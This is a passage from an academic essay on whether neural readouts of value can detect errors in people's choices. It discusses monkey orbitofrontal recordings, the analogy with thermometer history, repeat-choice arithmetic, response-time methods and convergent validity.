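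*The utility of goods or actions* (Petracca, 2022) gives an example of this ambiguity. It is unclear whether the orbitofrontal cortex receives information about the effort of acting from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region further back on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, or sends that region information about value. Someone reading a low score from the orbitofrontal cortex may therefore not know whether it already includes the effort of getting the snack.

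Fumagalli concludes that the search for a single "true utility" in the brain is futile, although he accepts that neural evidence can rule out some models of choice. His arguments count against an all-purpose index of value but are weaker against the claim that a particular signal can reveal a particular kind of error.

### A readout that contradicts a steady choice

Bernheim also considers a conflict between a neural measure and a choice. Suppose a man always chooses A over B, however and whenever anyone presents the choice, and nobody can induce him to choose B, yet a neural measure of his welfare unambiguously favors B. Bernheim would assume that the measure had missed something that mattered to the man, rather than declare him better off with B.

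He has several reasons for suspecting the measure. Researchers may find physical sensations easier to detect than abstract emotions such as shame, and so give them too much weight. Brain regions that respond to welfare may also have other functions, and the resulting noise may vary systematically, for example with the complexity of the options. Researchers also need rules for combining signals from different regions and times. If A feels better today but B will feel better tomorrow, they have to decide how much each day counts, and the recordings may give them no basis for this.

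These are good reasons, but the case is also set up to favour the choice, because the man never wavers and so gives no behavioural sign of a mistake. Bernheim discusses another man, who chooses A when someone describes the options aloud and B when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should be inclined to respect the choice of A. Bernheim thinks that a brain scan showing damage to the man's visual system would support the same conclusion, and he and Antonio Rangel have developed a general account of when to disregard ill-informed choices. So neural evidence can count against a choice, but this scan shows only that the man could not read, not how much he values A or B.

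A value readout can be right when a choice is wrong only if something goes wrong between valuing and acting. If a man wrongly believes that B will make him ill, his brain will probably assign B a low value, so the readout will be wrong too. But suppose a man has pressed the same button for years to get A, and keeps pressing it after losing his taste for A. The readout assigns B the higher value, and when he has to use unfamiliar buttons, he chooses B every time. Habit explains why he still presses the old button, and if the experimenters have reason to think that habit does not affect the readout, they can reasonably believe that he prefers B.

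In this example, his choices with the new buttons would have revealed the mistake without a scanner. The readout adds something only if experimenters can rely on it when they have no such choices to consult, or when his choices conflict and they need a reason to favor some over others.

### Testing the claim on monkeys

Padoa-Schioppa's group looked for such a conflict in monkeys. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, analysed recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of two monkeys choosing between juice A, which they preferred, and juice B. Coloured squares on a screen showed the juice by their colour and the amount by their number, and the monkeys chose by moving their eyes.

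In some trials, both offers appeared together. In others, they appeared one after the other, for half a second each, with a half-second gap between them. After another half-second, two coloured targets appeared, and a little later the monkey could look at one to choose the matching juice. The experimenters randomly mixed the two types of trial within each of 241 sessions and used the same amounts of juice in both. Any difference in choices between the two types therefore could not be due to the monkey becoming less thirsty or tiring of one juice.

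For simultaneous offers, Shi and colleagues modelled the probability of choosing B as

P(B) = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*q*B / *q*A))

where *q*A and *q*B are the amounts on offer and Φ converts the number in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. When the bracket equals zero, the probability is 50 per cent. This happens when *q*B / *q*A equals exp(−*a*₀ / *a*₁), which Shi and colleagues call the relative value, ρ. If ρ is 2, the monkey treats one unit of A as equal to two units of B. The size of *a*₁ shows how consistently it chooses the better offer. A similar model for sequential offers included an extra term for their order.

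When the offers came in sequence rather than simultaneously, the monkeys chose less consistently, favoured whichever juice came second (the order bias), and favoured juice A more strongly (the preference bias). To find out where these changes arose, Shi and colleagues examined three groups of cells. "Offer value" cells fire according to the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells according to the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and "chosen juice" cells according to which juice it chooses. Shi and colleagues assume that offer value cells supply the input to the decision and that the other two groups take part in making it.

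| Change with sequential offers | Offer value cells | Other cells | Where Shi and colleagues place its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less consistent choices | Firing varied less with value, and the reduction was correlated with the loss of consistency (0.2 to 0.3) | Chosen value cells also varied less, but this was not significantly correlated with the loss | At least partly in valuation |
| Order bias | No systematic difference between first and second offers | Activity of chosen value and chosen juice cells was weakly correlated with the bias (0.1 to 0.3) | In comparing the values |
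| Preference bias | No relation to the bias | Chosen value cells kept the relative value seen with simultaneous offers | After the comparison |

The preference bias is the most interesting case for the circularity argument, because the neural and behavioural measures of value differed. Shi and colleagues calculated a neural relative value from the chosen value cells. Suppose a cell's firing rate rises by 6 pulses a second for each unit of A on offer, and by 3 for each unit of B. The neural relative value is then 6 / 3 = 2. Across 52 cells, the neural relative value in sequential trials matched the relative value implied by the monkeys' choices in simultaneous trials, but was lower than the one implied by their choices in sequential trials.

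Suppose the cells and the simultaneous choices both give A a value of 2 relative to B, but the sequential choices give 2.5. In a sequential choice between 4 units of A and 9 of B, A is worth 8 and B is worth 9 by the neural measure, but the monkey takes A. Shi and colleagues conclude that the bias led the monkeys to choose lower-value offers, and say that choices alone could not have shown this. They suspect that a monkey sometimes had not decided, or had forgotten its decision, by the time the targets appeared, and then chose the juice it usually preferred.

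The neural scale depended partly on choices. Shi and colleagues used values inferred from choices to interpret the recordings, and they state that their analyses of the cells relied on behavioural measures. But after selecting the cells, they calculated the neural relative value from firing rates and amounts of juice, so it could differ from the value implied by the monkeys' choices. This supports Padoa-Schioppa's claim that a signal first matched to choices can later conflict with them.

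It is harder to show that the choices were mistakes. To infer this, Shi and colleagues must assume that the cells represent value in the same way in both types of trial, and that their activity reflects everything the monkey cares about. Bernheim's reply about the man who always takes A also applies here, since the cells may not reflect some advantage of choosing A. Shi and colleagues leave open the possibility that avoiding the bias would have taken more energy than the lost juice was worth, but argue that any such energy use did not enter into the decision itself. Their argument also rests partly on the simultaneous choices, which had already shown that the monkeys treated identical offers differently in the two types of trial. The recordings gave a reason to trust one set of choices over the other.

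The statistical evidence also has weaknesses. The neural relative values rose less steeply than those implied by the sequential choices (*p* = 0.02). Measurement error in the behavioural estimates would also flatten this slope, and the sequential choices were the less consistent ones. The effect is probably small, given hundreds of trials in each session, but it favours the conclusion. The account of the order bias has a larger gap. The monkeys consistently favoured the second offer, yet the corresponding difference in the chosen value cells averaged close to zero, which Shi and colleagues say they cannot clearly explain. They also caution that the link between groups of cells and stages of a decision needs further confirmation.

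### What thermometers had

The best-known reply to the circularity argument comes from the history of temperature measurement. People accepted early thermometers partly because the readings rose when things felt hotter. Later, they used thermometers to correct their sense of hot and cold. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer shows a single temperature, and people trust it over their hands.

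Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this development in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The scientists he studies faced a similar circularity. To use mercury as a thermometer, they had to know how its expansion depended on temperature, but they seemed to need a thermometer to find that out. Chang argues that they made progress by starting from an imperfect standard, using it to build a better instrument, and then using that instrument to correct the standard. The circularity argument therefore cannot rest on a general rule that a measure can never correct the one it was based on.

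But those scientists had fixed points, which neuroeconomists may lack. Melting ice and the steam from boiling water provided nearly constant temperatures that different laboratories could reproduce without relying on anyone's sense of warmth. Even these fixed points had to be refined, since the temperature of boiling water itself varies with the vessel. Neuroeconomists can't use a snack as a fixed point, because its value varies between people and with how hungry a person is.

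Scientists could also test thermometers without going back to sensation. In the 1840s, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, which gave him a reason to prefer air. Later, physicists used thermodynamics to define temperature independently of any particular substance. Temperature also explains many things besides how warm an object feels, such as whether it melts and which way heat flows. The evidence for subjective value, by contrast, comes mostly from the choices and ratings it is supposed to explain.

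Cells also lack the fixed scale of a mercury thermometer. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that cells encoding the identity or value of particular goods became associated with different goods when the context changed. Petracca adds that cells in the orbitofrontal cortex adapt to the range of values on offer. The same firing rate can therefore stand for a small amount of juice in one session and a large amount in another. Researchers can recalibrate the readout for each new context, but if they use choices to do so, the readout loses some of its independence from choice in the very contexts where they hoped to rely on it.

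Correcting a preference, unlike correcting a sensation, also raises the question of a person's authority over her own life. Someone who misjudges the temperature of a bath can accept the thermometer's reading without giving up any of that authority. But if a neural measure conflicts with what she says she wants, she may reasonably ask why her own answer should not settle the matter.

### Is there a value to read?

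Both sides have so far assumed that the brain contains something like a value for a readout to measure. Hayden and Niv (2021) question this in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They use "value" to mean a single number for each option, on a common scale that covers apples, money and free time. They accept that the brain may calculate such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it usually does so when choosing.

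A system can choose well without computing the overall value of each option. When a swarm of bees looks for a new nest, each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features of a site, judges them poorly, and advertises the site to other bees if it seems good enough. Scouts recruit supporters for competing sites until one site wins. The amount of advertising correlates with a site's quality, but no bee has worked out the site's overall value. People may also compare options one feature at a time, stopping as soon as one feature settles the choice.

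Hayden and Niv describe a learning model to show how a brain could learn actions without values. The model has four actions, which earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, its tendencies to take these actions may have strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The model then chooses perfectly, since no action earns more than the third. But someone who decoded these tendencies could not tell that the second action earns more than the first, or that the fourth earns as much as the third.

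They cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that fits this idea. People learned to choose between two options that sometimes brought rewards, and separately between two that sometimes brought punishments. When they later chose between the worse of the two rewarding options and the better of the two punishing ones, they tended to take the punishing one. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

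Even a signal that followed value perfectly would face what Hayden and Niv call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". To show that cells encode value rather than expressed preference, researchers would have to find cases in which the two differ and the cells follow value. This test is impossible if value and preference never measurably differ, and if they can differ, it is unclear how to define value. Bernheim's objection is similar, but it concerns whether to trust the signal rather than what the signal encodes.

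Defenders of value signals have several answers. A commentary on Piantadosi and Hayden's earlier paper *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* points out that people constantly choose between goods with no features in common, such as money and food. It argues that the simple rules in that paper cannot handle these choices, which provide much of the evidence for neural value signals. This objection counts against those rules, but Hayden and Niv appeal to a wider range of models, some of which allow choices between very different goods.

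Evidence from brain scans also supports a common scale. In *Category-dependent and category-independent goal-value codes in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty found a region of the medial prefrontal cortex where the pattern of activity reflected value in the same way across different categories of item. This makes it less likely that the signal merely identifies the items, but it does not rule out attention, which can also rise with value in every category.

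Hayden and Niv object that in some studies a cell's response to an option depends on the alternative, as it would if the cell encoded a preference between the two. In an early experiment on monkeys, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The cells in Padoa-Schioppa's juice experiments did not show this dependence. Hayden and Niv acknowledge such findings, but say that most studies do find it.

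Hayden and Niv propose two tests whose results would be harder to explain away. The first is whether responses reflect the sum of the offers. If cells encode value on a common scale, their response to a new combination of two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no study that had tried this. The second test is to change what an animal or person chooses without changing what the options are worth, for example by making one option more familiar, and see whether the signal stays the same. They report that in research so far, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex has changed with the choices.

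The preference bias in the later study by Shi and colleagues comes close to passing this second test, because the monkeys' choices shifted towards juice A while the neural relative value did not. But the experimenters changed the task and then inferred from the cells that the value of the juices had stayed the same. A direct test would need evidence of this that did not come from the cells.

If Hayden and Niv are right, a readout cannot measure how much more a woman values chocolate than crisps, because her brain does not represent that amount. She could still prefer the chocolate, since a ranking does not require a number for each option, and she could still take the crisps by mistake. A readout might detect that mistake from other signs in her brain, such as the features she compared or the action she was preparing before she reached for the nearest packet.

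## Allowing for error in the choices

According to the fourth premise of the circularity argument, no further evidence can show which is wrong when a readout and a choice disagree. But if the error in the choice is random, varying from one occasion to the next, an experimenter can ask the person to choose again. Her second choice may be wrong too, but over many pairs the second choices can show whether the readout or her first choices were the better guide to her preferences.

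### Random error and the repeat-choice test

Suppose a woman picks the snack she prefers 80 per cent of the time, and a readout identifies it 90 per cent of the time. The errors are independent, so the readout is no more likely to be wrong when she is. It matches her choice when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The readout is right more often than she is, yet it scores only 74 per cent against her choices. Even a perfect readout would score only 80 per cent. To interpret the 74 per cent, we need to know how well one of her choices predicts another. Two of her choices between the same snacks agree in

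0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68 per cent of cases. So the readout predicts a new choice better than her own earlier choice does, which is evidence that it tracks her preference better.

To get the general formula, score a choice +1 if it matches her preference and −1 if it doesn't. The average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for her choices and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the readout. If the experimenter decides at random which snack in each pair counts as the target, these averages are also the correlations of choice and readout with preference. Call them *c* and *r*. With independent errors, correlations multiply:

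correlation of the readout with a second choice = *r* × *c* = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

correlation of the first choice with a second choice = *c* × *c* = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

A correlation of *k* corresponds to agreement in (1 + *k*) / 2 of cases, which gives 74 and 68 per cent again. Since *c* appears in both products, the readout wins exactly when *r* is greater than *c*. The experimenter can also work backwards to the accuracies, although she never observes a preference. The square root of 0.36 gives *c* = 0.6, and 0.48 / 0.6 gives *r* = 0.8. (A related formula uses three different measures in place of repeated choices.)

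| How often her choices are right | Agreement of two choices | Score of a 90% accurate readout | Score of a perfect readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 95% |

A readout can be this good even if its labels contain errors. Suppose a brain signal is always stronger for the snack she prefers, and she chooses that snack in 80 of 100 training pairs. The decoder learns that she is more likely to choose the snack with the stronger signal, so it predicts that snack every time. Its predictions match her preference in all 100 pairs, even though 20 of the labels were wrong, much as the formula for parcel weights improved on the man's guesses.

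The formula treats all pairs as equally difficult, which they rarely are. Suppose the woman is right 90 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 70 per cent on hard ones, while a readout is right 100 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 55 per cent on hard ones. If half the pairs are easy, she is right 80 per cent of the time and the readout 77.5 per cent. But the readout predicts 71 per cent of her new choices, while her earlier choices predict 70 per cent, because her new choices are more often right on easy pairs, where the readout is more accurate than she is. Experimenters should therefore compare the readout with earlier choices separately for pairs of similar difficulty.

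The 2011 data that Webb and colleagues reanalysed allow a rough version of the test. One choice predicted the other in 90.7 per cent of pairs, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted choices 58 to 60 per cent of the time. From these figures, the formula gives an accuracy of about 95 per cent for the choices and 60 per cent for the brain activity. The volunteers may have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make the choices seem more accurate than they were, but memory is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A perfect readout would have scored about 95 per cent, so a readout would have had to score between 91 and 95 per cent to pass.

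### Why repetition does not expose a systematic error

The arithmetic changes if the woman makes the same mistake every time, for example if bright packets always lead her to choose the snack she likes less. If this happens in 20 of 100 pairs, a readout that reproduces her mistakes scores 100 per cent and one that identifies her preferences perfectly scores 80 per cent, so the worse measure of her preferences gets the higher score.

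Asking her to choose again does not help, because her second choices all match her first. The formula therefore implies that she is never wrong, and the readout that corrects her mistakes fails the test.

A readout can also pass when it should fail. Suppose a participant chooses between two snacks in each of 100 pairs. In 60 ordinary pairs, she takes the snack she prefers 90 per cent of the time. In the other 40, a bright packet leads her to the wrong snack 70 per cent of the time. On average, she gets the snack she prefers in 66 pairs (54 + 12). A decoder trained on her choices learns to predict the preferred snack in the ordinary pairs and the bright packet in the others. It predicts 82 per cent of her new choices, while her own earlier choices predict 72 per cent. But it identifies the snack she prefers in only 60 pairs, six fewer than she does. It has removed the randomness from her choices,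 including the times when she ignored the packet and took the snack she preferred.

The repeat-choice test therefore assumes that the errors in the readout, the first choice and the second choice are independent, that the readout and the choices share no systematic error, and that her preference stays the same between the choices. Bernheim showed that no data can identify well-being without assumptions, and the same is true of preference here. But researchers can check at least some of these assumptions against evidence.

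### Whether choice errors begin in the value signal

A readout of value can reveal a slip of the hand. But if the value signal itself fluctuates and is briefly higher for the crisps than for the chocolate the woman usually prefers, a readout taken at that moment will also rank the crisps first.

Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, used fMRI to look for the source of such errors. Each of the 33 participants made 108 choices. On each trial, they saw a line on a graph and used a trackball to pick a point on it. A point such as (10, 35) stood for an even chance of winning 10 or 35 tokens. Another point on the same line might be (45, 10). The slope and position of the line changed from trial to trial, which altered how many tokens of one kind a participant had to give up to get more of the other.

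Someone's choices violate consistency if some of them imply that she ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, and another implies that she ranks B above A. Every participant had at least one violation. The median was 59, compared with about 4,570 for simulated participants who chose at random.

To measure the inconsistency of a single choice, Kurtz-David and colleagues fitted a utility function to each participant's choices. For each trial, they calculated how much the budget would have to shrink before it contained no lottery that this function ranked above the chosen one. They combined these amounts into an overall score, then recalculated it with one trial left out. The difference between the two scores measured how much that trial contributed to the participant's inconsistency.

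Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex rose with the value of the chosen lottery and also with the severity of the inconsistency. It may seem odd that a value region should be more active during worse choices. The study's model explains this by adding a random fluctuation to each option's value:

momentary value = usual value + fluctuation

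Suppose two options usually have values of 4 and 2, but both values fluctuate. The second option is chosen only when fluctuations lift its value above the first's. If most fluctuations are small but a few are large and positive, as is common in neural activity, this usually happens because the second option's value has jumped, not because the first's has dropped. The signal for the chosen option is therefore unusually strong when the choice is inconsistent with the options' usual values. A high readout could mean either that a person has a lasting liking for an option or that its value has briefly surged.

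Kurtz-David and colleagues also tested whether clumsiness or misreading explained inconsistent choices. Participants moved the cursor to a marked spot in one extra task and to given coordinates in another. Those who were less precise in these tasks were not significantly more inconsistent in their choices. Kurtz-David and colleagues also cite a study that attributed 89 per cent of deviations from the best choice to errors in working out value, and the other 11 per cent to perception and selecting an action. If snack choices were similar, a readout of momentary value recorded during a choice would share about nine in ten of the person's random errors, however good the scanner was.

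This does not invalidate the repeat-choice test, as long as the second choice is made after the fluctuation has passed. But it limits how much such a readout can improve on the first choice. It also makes agreement with the choice made during the recording misleading, because a readout that followed every fluctuation in value could match all of those choices and still be wrong about the woman's usual preference 20 per cent of the time. Experimenters can reduce these errors by recording her response to each snack on several occasions and averaging the results.

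The evidence suggests that errors begin in valuation, but the study can't show that fluctuations in these regions caused the inconsistent choices. The anterior cingulate also responds to difficulty and helps monitor one's own actions, so some of its activity might reflect a participant noticing a poor choice. The results held after controlling for difficulty and confidence, although the study inferred confidence from the estimated values instead of asking participants to report it. Kurtz-David and colleagues found no significant brain activity when they used a simpler index based on counting violations, which they attribute to the index being zero on most trials. Some inconsistency may also come from people changing their approach. Eight of the 33 participants appeared to do so between blocks of trials, but the main result held when the analysis accounted for this.

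In their monkey experiment, Shi and colleagues also traced part of the inconsistency to valuation, but attributed the two systematic biases to a later stage of the decision. If the same is true of people, a readout of value may be better at revealing some systematic errors than at removing random ones. The repeat-choice test would not detect this advantage, because the person would keep repeating those errors.

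It is also debatable whether a choice that follows a momentary value is an error. Ryan Webb, one of the researchers on the fMRI study, told the Rotman School of Management that someone who values Coke more than Pepsi should choose Coke every time, but that because of noisy neural activity, "every so often, the Pepsi is better than the Coke". Choosing the Pepsi is a mistake if the readout is meant to capture the person's usual ranking, but not if it is meant to capture what she wants at that moment. Glimcher (2022) argues in *Efficiently irrational* that inconsistent choices reflect an efficient compromise, since making the choice mechanism more precise takes more resources and brings diminishing benefits. Even if he is right, an efficient mechanism can produce individual choices that go against a person's usual ranking.

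### Preferences that change during the experiment

People may also reverse a choice because they now want something else. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay, up to 3 dollars, for each of 60 snacks. The participants then lay in a scanner and made 210 choices between pairs of the snacks. Each snack appeared seven times, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice.

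Participants chose the snack with the higher stated value on only 64 per cent of trials. When a pair appeared for the second time, participants were less likely to repeat their choice if more trials had passed since the first. If each choice combined a fixed preference with independent random error, the number of trials in between would not affect how often participants repeated their choice.

Zylberberg and colleagues modelled the change with a rule. Each snack starts with its stated value. After every choice, the value of the chosen snack goes up by a fixed amount and the value of the rejected one goes down by the same amount. They found the amount that best fitted each participant's choices, and the average was about 0.18 dollars. With that amount, if someone takes crisps worth 1.50 dollars over an apple worth 1.40, the crisps are then worth 1.68 and the apple 1.22.

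The updated values explained choices better than the stated ones. They also explained response times better, although Zylberberg and colleagues had not used response times to calculate the updated values. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the BOLD signal rose with the updated value of the chosen snack even after the researchers controlled for its stated value. So when brain activity doesn't match an earlier rating, the rating may be out of date.

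A change in preference can make a readout pass the repeat-choice test when it should fail. Suppose a woman always takes the snack she prefers at the time, but her preference reverses in 20 of 100 pairs between morning and afternoon. Her morning choices therefore match 80 of her afternoon choices. A readout taken just before the afternoon choices identifies her current preference in 90 pairs, so it predicts those choices better than her morning choices do, even though she never made a mistake. A readout of the same accuracy taken in the morning would have matched only 74 afternoon choices. Experimenters should therefore record the readout at the same time as the first choice.

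Experimenters should also leave a long enough gap before the second choice. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people choose in a state of mind that lasts for several trials. For instance, a picture of French fries might remind someone that she wants something salty, and she might then favour salty snacks for a while. If she chooses again while still in that state, a readout may predict her choice well because the readout and the choice both reflect the same passing desire. Testing her again on other days would better indicate her lasting preferences, but would also give those preferences more time to change. Experimenters therefore have to decide how lasting a preference they want to measure.

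### Whether choosing itself changes preferences

The act of choosing may also make people like what they chose more. In a procedure that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Many psychologists concluded that choosing had changed the participants' preferences.

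In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that these results could arise even if preferences never changed. Suppose a woman values the crisps at 5.5 and the apple at 4.5, but her ratings are noisy and she happens to give both a 5. She then takes the crisps because she likes them more. When she rates them both again, her ratings will on average be 5.5 and 4.5. The crisps seem to have gained half a point and the apple to have lost as much, although her choice only revealed a difference that noise had hidden in her first ratings.

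The updating rule used by Zylberberg and colleagues is open to the same objection, since it might be correcting inaccurate stated values. To test this, they applied it to the trials in reverse order. If the true values never changed, the order should make no difference. The rule explained the choices better in the actual order, both in this dataset and in a second. In a third, they found no significant difference and could not say why. Participants in that experiment had alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and choosing the one they liked less, which may have affected their values in a way that the rule does not capture.

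The reversal test is good evidence that values changed during the first two experiments, but it doesn't show that choosing caused the change. Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced the effect with a model in which people's thoughts about a snack carry over from one trial to the next. In that model, a choice reveals the person's current state of mind but doesn't have to change it.

If choosing changes preferences, or people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, the test becomes harder for a readout to pass. Suppose the woman in the first example repeats her earlier choice from memory in half the pairs and chooses afresh in the rest. Her two choices now agree in 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 68 = 84 per cent of pairs. The 90 per cent accurate readout still scores 74 per cent and a perfect one 80 per cent, so both fall below 84 per cent and fail. Using many pairs and waiting longer before repeating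 them would reduce the effect of memory, but a longer wait would not remove a lasting change in preference.

### Correcting choices without a scanner

Even a readout that passes the repeat-choice test may be an expensive way to correct random errors. If the woman is right 80 per cent of the time and makes three independent choices from the same pair, the snack she picks most often is the one she prefers in

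0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90 per cent of cases. Three choices are therefore about as good as the readout in the first example.

Response times add information and take almost no extra effort to record. A single choice does not show how strongly someone prefers an option, but people often choose faster when their preference is stronger (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019, *Revealed strength of preference*).

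Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, a working paper that appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021, use this regularity to correct for noise. They define a preference by the average difference in value between two options, and show that choice frequencies alone cannot reveal it without assumptions about the noise. Suppose a woman takes crisps over chocolate 60 times out of 100. On those occasions, the crisps are ahead by 1 point, but on the other 40 the chocolate is ahead by 3. The average difference is

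(60 × 1 − 40 × 3) / 100 = −0.6

so she prefers the chocolate on average, although she takes it less often. Someone who saw only her choices would get this wrong, but her response times offer a clue, because she takes the chocolate quickly and the crisps slowly.

The method assumes that a larger difference in value on a given occasion always produces a faster choice. Let *p* be the share of trials on which she takes the crisps, and let *F* be the share of choices of a given snack that she has made by time *t*. The data reveal a preference for the crisps if, for every *t*,

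*p* × *F*crisps(*t*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *F*chocolate(*t*)

In other words, for any time limit, she must have chosen the crisps within it at least as often as the chocolate. We can then match every choice of chocolate with a choice of crisps that was at least as fast, and therefore at least as strong, so the average difference cannot favour the chocolate. In the example, the condition fails because the chocolate choices were faster, so the experimenter draws no conclusion about the crisps.

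If the noise is assumed to be symmetric as well, response times can also predict choices between options that the person has never compared. Suppose she has chosen 20 times between an apple and a pretzel and 20 times between a pear and the same pretzel. Her ten fastest choices of the apple all took less than 1.2 seconds, while her ten fastest choices of the pear took up to 1.8 seconds. Ten is half of the trials in each set, so the shorter time for the apple implies that she prefers it to the pretzel more strongly than she prefers the pear to the pretzel. The method therefore predicts that she will choose the apple over the pear.

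Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested such predictions on choices between gambles. The method predicted 76 per cent of new choices in one dataset and 72 per cent in another, while none of the four standard models they tried exceeded 60 per cent. They report that it had earlier predicted 81 per cent of new snack choices. These scores are higher than the 61.3 per cent that Smith and colleagues' decoder achieved in a scanner, but the tasks were different and the response-time method could use repeated choices by the same people. It needs those repetitions and a reference option like the pretzel. Its advantage also disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani made a stronger assumption about the noise and used it to predict how often people would choose each option.

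This method handles only random error. It assumes that the noise averages out to zero, so anything that consistently pushes a person towards an option counts as part of her preference. If bright packaging always makes the crisps seem 2 points better, she will choose them more often and more quickly, which the method treats as evidence that she prefers them.

### Using response times against a known bias

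*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) shows that response times can correct some systematic errors if researchers can also reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose a canteen randomly assigns customers to two ordering screens, one with crisps preselected and the other with an apple. On the crisps screen, 80 per cent take crisps, and on the apple screen, 60 per cent take an apple. Each default attracts some people who would otherwise have chosen the other snack, so neither figure shows what customers prefer.

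Benkert and colleagues assume that the two defaults would push an indifferent person equally hard, and that she would accept either one equally fast. Say this takes her 2 seconds. Someone who really prefers crisps will accept the crisps default faster than that, and someone who accepts it more slowly really prefers the apple. The same reasoning applies to the apple screen. Researchers don't know the 2 seconds in advance, but they can find the time by which the share of customers who have accepted crisps on one screen and the share who have accepted the apple on the other add up to 100 per cent. If those shares are 55 and 45 per cent, then 55 per cent of customers prefer crisps.

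They applied the method to data from an experiment that also included a neutral presentation, so they could check the result. They call its accuracy striking and report that it did better than other proposed methods. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) have also used response times to measure systematic bias in survey answers. So the behavioural alternative to a readout can sometimes correct systematic errors too. But the canteen method estimates how many people prefer each snack, not which snack a particular woman prefers, and it requires researchers to know about the bias and be able to create an equal one in the opposite direction.

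### What a readout would have to add

When the error in the choices is random, a neural readout has to improve on predictions that already use the person's own ratings, repeated choices and response times. Those predictions would be much harder to improve on than the ones in Webb and colleagues' comparison, which used prices and strangers' star ratings.

A neural readout has a clearer advantage when there is no relevant behaviour to correct. Smith and colleagues wanted to predict choices that economists cannot observe, and without a choice there is no response time to use. Experimenters still need some choices to train the decoder, but these can be between other options.

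It might also help with systematic errors that arise after the brain has valued the options. If the man who keeps pressing an old button for A does so quickly out of habit, both his response times and any further presses will suggest a strong preference for A. The experimenters would need evidence other than more presses of that button to confirm a readout that ranked B first.

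## Checking a readout against other measures of value

Having a woman repeat her choices cannot reveal a mistake she makes every time, but a different kind of measure might. Suppose bright packets distort her choices but not her ratings of unwrapped snacks. If a readout agrees with her ratings where they conflict with her choices, that is some evidence that it tracks her underlying preference. Psychologists call this convergent validity, which is support for a measure from its agreement with different methods of measuring the same thing.

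### Convergent and discriminant validity

The idea comes from research on personality and ability tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) points out that every score reflects both the trait a researcher wants to measure and the method used. Someone who likes to tick high numbers will score high on any questionnaire that uses a numbered scale, so two such questionnaires can agree even if they measure unrelated traits.

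They therefore distinguish reliability, which is agreement between measurements made by methods as similar as possible, from validity, which is agreement between measurements made by methods as different as possible. Many cases fall in between. The repeat-choice test is closer to a test of reliability, because it relies on choices throughout.

To separate trait from method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

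1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree substantially.
2. They should agree more than measures that have neither trait nor method in common.
3. They should also agree more than measures of different traits that use the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

The first requirement concerns convergent validity. The others concern discriminant validity, which a measure lacks if it correlates too highly with measures of something else.

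A 1937 animal experiment shows why both matter. Anderson measured hunger and thirst with a running wheel and with an obstruction box, where an animal must cross a barrier to reach what it wants. The two measures of hunger had a correlation of 0.48, higher than the 0.35 between hunger in the box and thirst in the wheel. But hunger and thirst in the wheel had a correlation of 0.87, about as high as each had with itself when Anderson repeated the test. The wheel seems to have measured mainly how much an animal runs, though the 0.48 alone would have made it look like a better measure of hunger.

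A value readout needs the same scrutiny. Suppose it correlates at 0.6 with a woman's ratings of how much she wants each snack, and the experimenters use the same recordings to compute a readout of how strongly each picture holds her attention. If the two readouts correlate at 0.8, the value readout may largely measure attention. A decoder like the one Smith and colleagues built, which uses any signals in the brain that help predict choice, could easily fail this test and still predict choices well.

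Campbell and Fiske concede that methods are rarely fully independent, so researchers may have to settle for "relative validity", meaning that two measures share something specific to the trait beyond what their methods have in common. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add that the original procedure mixes real relationships with measurement error and has no formal significance tests. They propose measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations without the measurement error, and testing the requirements statistically. They also stress that one researcher's unwanted method effect may be another's trait. If a woman will choose a snack but won't work for it, her effort might be a poor measure of value, or it might measure something else well.

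### Estimating accuracy from three measures

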